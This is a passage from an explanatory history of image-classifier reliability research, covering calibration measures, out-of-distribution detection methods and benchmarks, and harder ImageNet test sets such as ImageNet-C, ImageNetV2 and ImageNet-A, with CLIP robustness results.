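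The measure also covers only the class the model ranks first. A doctor may need to know whether a predicted 10% chance of an aggressive cancer is accurate even when a benign tumour is more likely. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) showed that measuring each class separately can change which of two methods appears better calibrated. On ImageNet, ordinary histogram binning had an expected calibration error of 0.015, against 0.083 for a version that corrected each class separately. Measured class by class, the errors were 0.181 for the ordinary version and 0.156 for the per-class version.

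Calibration error also still has the weakness that Brier noticed in 1950, which is that a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that says 50% for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. More generally, a model that always states the base rate, meaning how common each class is, has zero calibration error. The Brier score penalises such a model for failing to tell one picture from another, but it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

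Researchers have proposed several fixes. Nixon and colleagues introduced static calibration error, which covers the probabilities of all classes, and adaptive calibration error, which also adjusts the bins so each holds the same number of predictions. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adaptive versions depend less on the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues borrowed a small-sample correction from meteorology. They also proposed a form of scaling that limits a model to a fixed set of probabilities, which makes its calibration error measurable.

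Researchers still use both of Nixon and colleagues' measures, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), but these have not replaced expected calibration error. Hekler and colleagues used it as their main measure in 2025, with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and reported the Brier score and other measures in an appendix.

### Did the cheap fix help?

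Interest in calibration spread quickly after 2017. Within two years, Nixon and colleagues called expected calibration error the default measure in research and industry, and credited it with a surge of new methods. Researchers studying other problems also use calibration measures. For example, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether these measures can predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose on corrupted images.

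What was new in 2017 was a demonstration that widely admired neural networks were badly calibrated. A single score and a simple fix cannot fully explain the interest that followed, because expected calibration error dated from 2015 and Platt scaling from 1999. Adversarial examples had a similar history, attracting little interest from deep learning researchers until they were shown to fool AlexNet.

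The score and the fix probably made the finding easier to act on. Researchers could calculate the calibration error from existing test sets, report it in a table and improve it in small steps. Temperature scaling also left accuracy unchanged, whereas adversarial training usually lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Temperature scaling's failures on distorted images gave researchers a harder problem to work on, without which interest in the subject might have ended.

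Nixon and colleagues found that expected calibration error gives better scores to correction methods that share its assumptions, such as equal-width bins, so some of the improvements in those tables may have come from matching the measure.

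## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Good calibration does not help a classifier with an image that belongs to none of its classes, such as a chest X-ray. Statisticians and computer vision researchers had worked on rejecting such inputs for decades. Deep learning researchers took up the problem in large numbers only after 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel supplied a set of tasks, a score for comparing methods and a simple baseline.

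### Outliers, rejection and open sets

In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace the subject to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that differs markedly from the rest of its sample. In novelty detection, engineers train a program on normal examples alone, and it flags anything that doesn't resemble them. One well-known method, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the training data and classifies everything outside it as novel.

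A classifier can also have a reject option, like the hospital model that could decline cases for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 10 points for a mistake and 1 for declining, it should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. However, *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) explains that engineers choose and check the rejection rule on familiar data. Nothing guarantees that the rule will reject an input unlike that data.

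Open-set recognition is closer to the X-ray problem. Researchers train a classifier on, say, six of the ten handwritten digits, then test whether it can identify those six and reject the other four. OpenMax, presented at CVPR in 2016, did this with a deep network by adding an "unknown" class. That class's score rose when the network's raw outputs looked unusual for the most likely classes.

Several things kept this work on the margins of deep learning research. Many older methods estimate how common inputs like the current one are, which becomes much harder as images gain pixels. Research communities also worked separately and used different names for the problem. Salehi and colleagues say that earlier anomaly detection studies of deep classifiers often used poor or private datasets. The ImageNet contest gave teams no reason to work on detection, because every test image belonged to one of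 the 1,000 classes and declining to answer could only lower a team's score.

An obvious remedy is to add a "none of these" class and train the network on examples of it, but no finite collection of examples can cover everything that belongs in that class. Shafaei and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser for English, and ask whether "none" would mean all other languages or every conceivable sound. In their paper, five well-known ImageNet networks without such a class labelled an image of pure noise as a chain-link fence, a poncho, chain mail, a window screen and a cardigan.

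### A simple method for others to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a number that every softmax classifier already produces, the confidence in its top answer, which they called the maximum softmax probability. Their detector accepts an input only if this number is above a threshold. The method doesn't require retraining the network or collecting unfamiliar examples. They tested whether the number could separate right answers from wrong ones, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

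Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the detector's threshold, and the best threshold depends on whether it is worse to accept an unfamiliar input or reject a familiar one. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which covers every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

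Suppose three familiar photographs have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40. There are nine ways to pair a familiar photograph with an unfamiliar one. The 0.99 is higher than all three unfamiliar confidences, while the 0.90 and the 0.60 are each higher than only the 0.50 and the 0.40. The familiar photograph has the higher confidence in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

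AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated network can still have a high AUROC. The CIFAR-100 network that averaged 77% confidence on random noise had an AUROC of 88% for distinguishing noise from real test images. Results on other tasks varied widely.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
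| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75% |
| Newspaper sentences | Tweets | 80% |
| Newspaper sentences | Blog posts | 61% |
| English speech | English speech with restaurant noise | 98% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% |

The method performed worst when the two sources were most alike. It did only a little better than chance on blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper prose than tweets are.

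To show that others could beat this baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a component that reconstructs each input and learns to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. On one speech network, it raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. They called the subject underexplored, hoped others would surpass their results, and listed the choice of standard tasks and measures among their contributions. But they saw no need for other researchers to use exactly the same datasets, and suggested choosing a variety. That made it easier to start working on the subject, but probably made later results harder to compare.

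ICLR accepted the paper for its 2017 conference, which showed that a deliberately simple baseline on an unfashionable problem could pass peer review. In a later survey, Salehi and colleagues say the paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", but Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so the claim is partly his own. The evidence for the paper's influence is more independent. Shafaei's team adopted its method as a baseline within two years, and a later benchmark team that did not include Hendrycks called the paper seminal.

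### ODIN and Outlier Exposure

Liang, Li and Srikant soon beat the baseline with ODIN, a method that also leaves the trained network unchanged (*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, 2017). ODIN first applies temperature scaling, the method Guo and colleagues used for calibration. This scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence.

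Suppose a familiar photograph of a schnauzer has raw scores of 10 and 9 for two similar breeds and 0 for "ship", while an X-ray has scores of 3, 0 and 0 for the same classes. The softmax gives the schnauzer a confidence of 73% and the X-ray 91%, but a detector should rank the familiar image higher. At a temperature of 1,000 it does, with 33.46% for the schnauzer and 33.40% for the X-ray. This is because confidence at high temperatures depends on how far the top score is above the average of the others, which is 5.5 points for the schnauzer and 3 for the X-ray. The new percentages are useless as measures of confidence, but detection depends only on their order.

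ODIN then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the network's confidence in its top class:

x̃ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ log *S*(*x*; *T*))

Here *S* is the top confidence at temperature *T*, and ε is the size of the nudge. The nudge is much like the fast gradient sign method in reverse, since that attack lowers confidence in the correct class. Liang and colleagues found that the nudge can affect familiar images more than unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap in confidence between them.

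ODIN's best-known result came from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. With each method's threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the baseline also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. The improvement looks much smaller when measured by AUROC, which rose from 95.3% to 99.1%.

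ODIN performed worse in other settings. With a network of the same design trained on CIFAR-100, it wrongly accepted 17.3% of the cropped patches. When Liang and colleagues shrank the Tiny ImageNet pictures instead of cropping them, the error rate more than doubled, to 44.3%.

Even a detector that misses only 4.3% of unfamiliar images and rejects 5% of familiar ones can be wrong in most of its rejections if unfamiliar images are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, it would catch about 96 of them but also reject 495 familiar images, so about five out of six rejections would be mistakes. AUROC doesn't show this, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported AUPR, a measure that takes account of how common each kind of input is.

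Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and the size of its change to each input separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset and testing on the rest. Engineers can't do this for inputs they haven't anticipated. The paper reports that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter, but Hendrycks's team later left ODIN out of its own comparisons because this tuning gave it an advantage.

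Liang and colleagues had considered training a network on unfamiliar examples but judged it impractical because the possible examples are endless. Another team led by Hendrycks did so with a method called Outlier Exposure. Alongside the usual training, engineers train the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when shown images from a large and varied separate collection. The team reported that the resulting detectors also worked on kinds of outlier missing from the collection. Salehi and colleagues note that researchers in open-set recognition and anomaly detection published very similar ideas, and that each field treated its own version as new.

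### From small pictures to ImageNet

Most of this competition used images 32 pixels wide or smaller and no more than 100 classes. *MOS* (2021) describes detection for large classification tasks as largely unexplored. Its method sorts ImageNet's classes into groups and gives each group an extra class called "others". A photograph of a dog should count as "others" in every group except the one that contains its breed, whereas an X-ray should count as "others" in all of them. CVPR accepted the paper, and many later researchers reused some of its test images.

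In *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* (2019), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues looked mainly for strange objects in otherwise ordinary scenes, such as a sheep on a road. Some earlier tests had pasted objects into photographs, where mismatched lighting and edges revealed them. The team instead placed 250 different objects in a driving simulator, which lit them correctly. Applied to each pixel, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 87.7% but an AUPR of only 6.6%, because strange objects covered so little of each picture.

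That preprint appeared in November 2019, and ICML published the work in 2022 under a new title, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The delay doesn't by itself show that reviewers were reluctant, because the paper changed a great deal in between. The published version has two more authors, a different method for ImageNet, and a new dataset used to answer claims other researchers made in 2021. CVPR had also accepted *MOS* in the meantime, so at least some reviewers already welcomed work on detection at this scale.

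The new ImageNet method, MaxLogit, addresses a problem that was not apparent on small datasets. A network trained to recognize a hundred dog breeds may divide its confidence among several of them, so an ordinary dog looks unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore used the largest raw score, before the softmax. In the earlier example, this score is 10 for the schnauzer and 3 for the X-ray. MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from 84.6% to 87.2% on ImageNet, and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a large collection of scenes.

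The 2021 claims concerned Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. These models distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 so well that detection seemed nearly solved. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that more than 1,000 of the 22,000 classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the supposedly unfamiliar images often showed things the models had seen in training. They collected over 700,000 photographs of plants, animals and other organisms whose species are not in ImageNet-21K. On these, a Vision Transformer had an average AUROC of 53.7% with the maximum softmax probability and 61.9% with MaxLogit, where guessing would score 50%.

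### Tests that flattered the detectors

In 2018 Shafaei and colleagues showed that a convenient test can exaggerate progress. They trained an ordinary two-class network to distinguish images in a familiar dataset from images in one unfamiliar dataset. It was almost perfect on images from those two sources, but its average accuracy dropped to 68% when the unfamiliar images came from a third source. Half the images were unfamiliar, so guessing would have scored 50%.

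In their remedy, OD-test, researchers train on one dataset, choose the threshold and other settings with a second, and test on a third, repeating this for many combinations. ODIN still did best on the larger, more varied images in this fairer test, but its scores were no longer near-perfect, with average accuracy below 80%. On average over all datasets, simply comparing an image's pixels with those of the nearest training image beat the maximum softmax probability. It also beat an ensemble of five networks, the kind of method that Ovadia and colleagues later found best for calibration on distorted images.

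Shafaei and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers did not, on average, make better detectors, and that an older network design often beat a newer, more accurate one. A later paper on open-set recognition, *A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?*, instead found that accuracy and detection were closely linked across many designs. The two studies used different datasets and methods, so both findings may hold. If the later finding holds generally, part of the progress in detection came from work on improving classifier accuracy, and researchers proposing a detection method need to show that it adds something beyond a better classifier.

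By 2022 researchers had proposed dozens of methods but had not agreed on how to rank them. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues complained that some papers reported only the datasets on which their methods did well. Scores on some tests had passed 99%, leaving little room for improvement, and teams resized and cropped images differently. Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods with the same code on nine benchmarks, some from neighbouring fields. They found that methods that leave the trained network unchanged were generally no worse than those that require new training. Training on extra outlier images, as in Outlier Exposure, did not clearly help.

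They also cleaned the test sets, for example by removing 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images that showed objects from CIFAR-10's classes. Earlier tests that kept such images had penalised detectors for correctly accepting them. They also separated "near" datasets, whose images resemble the training images in style, from "far" datasets, such as textures, which are usually easier to reject.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenOOD v1.5* that OpenOOD also had a data leak, because the outliers it supplied for training shared categories with the outliers in its tests. Methods that trained on outliers therefore had the much easier task of recognising categories they had already been trained on. Version 1.5 uses separate categories of outliers for training, tuning and testing, and extends the comparison of nearly 40 methods to ImageNet. No method came first on every dataset.

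Some of the researchers who repaired the benchmarks had also developed competing detection methods. Yixuan Li co-wrote the detection method ODIN and both versions of the OpenOOD benchmark, and Hendrycks co-wrote the first version. The code and leaderboard are public, so outsiders can at least check the results.

Many papers report a "false positive rate" at 95%, but they define it in opposite ways. For Liang and colleagues, it is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In Hendrycks's ImageNet paper, it is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The two versions of OpenOOD differ in the same way. Figures copied from different papers into one table may therefore measure different errors. AUROC is the same under both definitions, so it is safer for comparing papers.

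### What a detector should reject

Zhang and colleagues found that even influential papers had not formally defined an out-of-distribution input. Roughly, they call a source of data out-of-distribution if nearly all of its examples lie where the source of the training data has almost none. Pictures of cars are out-of-distribution for an animal classifier because no training example pairs such a picture with the label "car".

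It is harder to decide whether a blurred photograph of a dog counts as unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues treat it as familiar because "dog" is still the right answer, and they want the classifier to give that answer. When they added distorted photographs, drawings and other changed versions of the familiar classes to the tests, all current approaches had serious difficulty. The detectors were evidently reacting to style and image quality as well as content.

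Hendrycks and Gimpel counted noisy English speech as out-of-distribution and gave detectors credit for flagging it. In their main speech test, the noise more than doubled the recogniser's errors, so a warning made sense. In another test, the noise barely raised the network's error rate, from 29.69% to 30.43%, but their added component still flagged the noisy recordings. They thought such warnings might matter in practice, though an operator who only wants to avoid mistakes would find most of them a nuisance.

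*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to the popular approach itself, which is to train a classifier on familiar data and then inspect its confidence, raw scores or internal features. Training teaches a classifier to tell its own classes apart, so its confidence reflects how clear that choice is rather than how unfamiliar the input is. A dog-breed classifier may have low confidence on a schnauzer because two breeds look alike, and high confidence on an X-ray because some pattern in it happens to favour one breed. The paper also argues that detection has become popular at the expense of models that keep working when conditions change.

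The objection explains why results were so poor on unfamiliar species, where the classes are similar and the pictures have much the same style. Confidence can still be a good clue, as an AUROC of 95% on some tasks shows, even if it measures something else. Yang and colleagues defend such methods as practical because engineers can add them to an existing network without expensive retraining.

A more direct approach, which often fails in practice, is to train a model of the familiar data and reject any input to which it assigns low probability. One such model, PixelCNN++, did worse than guessing in some of Shafaei's tests, and Salehi and colleagues report that similar models can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

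Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued that the problem is partly one of principle, because probability density depends on how the data is represented. If brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all are equally typical. Squaring each value loses no information, but it makes the density at the point that was 0.1 nine times the density at the point that was 0.9. They concluded that a sound detector should give the same result however the data is represented.

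ICLR's reviewers rejected the paper in 2020. According to TransferLab, which reviews machine learning research, the reviewers respected the attempt to challenge current practice but disagreed with that principle. This is only one decision, but the reviewers disputed the paper's argument and didn't need to be persuaded that detecting unfamiliar inputs was worth studying.

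## Harder versions of ImageNet as tests of reliability

Most photographs in the ordinary ImageNet test are clear close-ups, so it was a poor measure of how well classifiers handle blurred, snowy or cluttered pictures of familiar things. From 2019, researchers built harder versions with the same classes but different pictures. Anyone with an ImageNet model could test it on the new pictures without retraining.

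### Fog, frost and frosted glass

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a benchmark of 3.75 million images, ImageNet-C, from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They applied 15 types of corruption to every image, including random noise, motion blur, frosted glass, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They allowed researchers to train on any other images but discouraged training on the corruptions themselves. Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another.

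ImageNet-C measures average performance on images with the kinds of damage that happen by accident, rather than performance under adversarial attack. Speech researchers already took this approach, paying more attention to street noise and background chatter than to attacks.

Some corruptions do more harm than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared every model with AlexNet. For each type of corruption *c*, they added up the model's top-1 error *E* at the five severities *s* and divided by AlexNet's total:

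CE_c = Σₛ *E*(model, *s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with only two types.

| Errors, in % | Unaltered images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total for 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fog | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
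| New model, fog | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 40 | 42 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 250 |
| New model, brightness | 20 | 22 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 38 | 150 |

The new model's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, for fog and 150/250, or 60%, for brightness. Its mCE is therefore about 66%, which overstates its gain in robustness. The new model's error is 20 points lower than AlexNet's in every condition, including on unaltered images, so fog and brightness reduce both models' accuracy by the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also reported a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on unaltered images before dividing. In this example the relative score is 100% for both types, which means the new model is no more robust than AlexNet.

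Real networks showed much the same pattern. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on ordinary images, but its mCE was 76.7%, only 23% lower than AlexNet's. By the relative measure, robustness had barely changed or even declined between the two designs. Networks had become better at recognising damaged images mainly because years of competition on accuracy had made them better at recognising images in general.

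### A second ImageNet, collected the same way

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 undamaged photographs, by repeating the original ImageNet collection as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals and asked online workers to select, from grids of 48, the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it was its selection frequency. For each class, the team chose ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images, and removed mislabelled ones by hand.

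| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. For the best model, the drop in top-5 accuracy cancelled about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracies well:

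new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were probably a little harder. Researchers had tuned their models on the same validation images for years, but if overfitting to those images were the main cause of the drop, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, they gained slightly more, 1.11 points for every point on the original set. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

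They also drew two easier test sets from the same pool. On one, made of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. On the other, made of the ten most often selected pictures per class, it was 2.1 points higher. The choice among correctly labelled photographs changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the spread among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

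*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argued that the matching itself was flawed. If someone flips 10,240 fair coins ten times each, about ten will land heads every time, as two-headed coins would, but only about five of those ten will land heads on the next flip. Readings from ten workers per picture are similarly noisy. The Flickr pool contained many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, which its creators had already filtered, so a high reading was more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr picture.

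Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture in both sets to 40 workers. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht's team had measured 71% and 73%. When Engstrom's team repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' judgments per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

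This is good evidence that much of the drop came from pictures that people found less clear-cut, but it doesn't entirely settle the matter. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified the old and new pictures about equally accurately, although three of the paper's team had also built the new test set. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) mentions that the drop may also come from a difference in how many pictures in each set show several objects. None of these explanations threatens the finding about rankings, but they make it unsafe to treat the full 11 to 14 points as a measure of how badly classifiers cope with new photographs.

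### Photographs chosen to fool a network

A third kind of test used real photographs selected because a network got them wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two such collections, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. The classes were chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, and not a minor one, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier.

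For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 pictures from the nature website iNaturalist and cut them to 8,925 with a basic filter. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture and discarded the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452 pictures, and picked 80 of these by hand.

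DenseNet-121, a network of a different design that was not used to select the images, classified only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get more than 90% right on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Some of the errors suggest that the networks relied on associations, such as those between snow and shovels or between hummingbird feeders and hummingbirds. One network classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin.

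ImageNet-O tests out-of-distribution detection with 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, selected because ResNet-50 gave each one a confident wrong label. Most earlier tests had used textures, scenes or noise, which a detector could reject from image statistics alone. Random guessing on ImageNet-O gives an AUPR of about 16.7%. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* lists 16.1% for DenseNet-121 and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a newer transformer. DeiT-base did much better than DenseNet-121 on ImageNet-A, with 28.2% accuracy.

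A test built from pictures that one network gets wrong may turn out to be easier than it looks. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but for more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Something similar had happened in language research with Swag, a test of common sense filtered in this way. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, slightly above a human expert.

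### Why the format suited authors and reviewers

Researchers working on out-of-distribution detection had been free to choose their datasets, so they could report the ones that made their methods look good. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022), Hendrycks credits ImageNet-C's influence partly to its fixed list of corruptions, which made that kind of selection harder. The number of corruptions also made the test harder to game, and existing ImageNet models could be tested on it without modification. Hendrycks was a participant, but his account is consistent with how conferences received this work. ICLR accepted ImageNet-C in 2019, ICML accepted the study by Recht and colleagues the same year, and CVPR accepted ImageNet-A in 2021.

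A reviewer who knew ImageNet could easily follow such a paper, because the classes and networks were familiar and the result was a single number in a table. An mCE of 76.7% or an accuracy of 2% also left far more room for progress than ordinary ImageNet did. Reviewers were already used to rewarding state-of-the-art results, and an author could now claim one in reliability.

The mCE score was less standardized than it looked. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), an early paper to report mCE for a new training method, notes that researchers had prepared the images in slightly different ways. Because the list of corruptions was fixed, authors could also tailor their methods to it without technically breaking the rule against training on ImageNet-C. Many tried to improve robustness by training on altered pictures, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite later work which found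 that some of these alterations helped only because they resembled the corruptions in the test.

### Few robustness techniques helped on new photographs

By 2020, researchers had enough models and test sets to check whether techniques that raised robustness scores also helped with ordinary changes in photographs. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Of the models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

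More accurate models usually do better on every test, so the study separated robustness from accuracy. It fitted a curve to the standard models that predicts accuracy on a changed test set from accuracy on the ordinary one. Effective robustness is how far a model beats that prediction:

ρ = accuracy on the changed set − accuracy predicted from the ordinary set

On the straight line that Recht's team found, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet would get 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change a technique makes to a model's accuracy on the changed test set.

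Most techniques gave little or no effective robustness on the natural test sets, which consist of unmodified pictures. Scores on artificial corruptions were only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and scores under deliberate attack were almost uncorrelated with it (−0.05). Adversarial training did make models steadier across neighbouring video frames, adding an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test. But it reduced ordinary accuracy so much that ResNet-50 models trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 models trained without it.

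Robustness research produced methods that worked for changes of style, though they did little for new photographs of the usual kind. The evidence came from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes. On this set, DeepAugment and AugMix, a pair of techniques that train on heavily altered pictures, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points and also improved its plain accuracy.

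Extra training data was the only thing that helped on several natural test sets, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Quantity alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million pictures did slightly worse than its ordinary accuracy predicted. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on smaller portions of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

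### CLIP and the case for varied data

A much larger gain came the next year from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a very large collection of captioned images. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models used this way shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on natural test sets by up to 75%.

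CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its captions and its training loss, and researchers disagreed about which of these made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) changed them one at a time. Replacing ImageNet's pictures with a more varied collection from Flickr made a substantial difference, and the paper ruled out the captions, the loss and the size of the training set as the main cause. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) pointed to an apparent counterexample, in which models trained with descriptive captions did better than models trained on images alone. That result is only indirect evidence about robustness, because it concerned adapting models to new tasks. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

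The experiments that changed one factor at a time are the best evidence here, and they suggest that robustness comes from the training data. High scores on tests of sketches and odd viewpoints may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a comparison that measured robustness with the Flickr collection, instead of ImageNet, as the baseline. In that comparison, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

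Li and colleagues make the same objection to ImageNet-C. They easily found blurred, noisy and snowy pictures in LAION, a collection of web images used to train many recent models. They therefore invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of small photographs or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 broad classes. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks a picture into bent vertical lines.

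That result answers part of the doubt, because the models had probably never been trained on these distortions. Some of the progress since 2019 must therefore come from more than familiarity with the distortions being tested. But the progress is far from complete. One large model classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures covered in stickers. After training on the distortions, it reached 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the stickered pictures, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise many more of the objects.

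### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use these test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and a set of sketches to study models that adjust to the images they receive. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the same sets except ImageNet-A. The table below gives accuracies from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) for one mid-sized version of CLIP, before and after further training on ImageNet.

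| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without ImageNet training | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| After fine-tuning with WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |

Even the lowest of these ImageNet-A scores is far above DenseNet-121's 2%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points but lowered it on ImageNet-A by about the same amount, so an engineer who checked only ImageNet would have missed the loss. WiSE-FT, which blends the original network with the fine-tuned one, avoided most of this loss. Techniques designed for robustness can therefore still matter, at least for preserving the robustness a model has gained from varied training data.

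Wrong labels are also becoming a limit on how well ImageNet can measure accuracy. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the whole ImageNet validation set, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, scores 91.3% with the original labels, but 96.9% on pictures that have a single object class and whose old and new labels agree.

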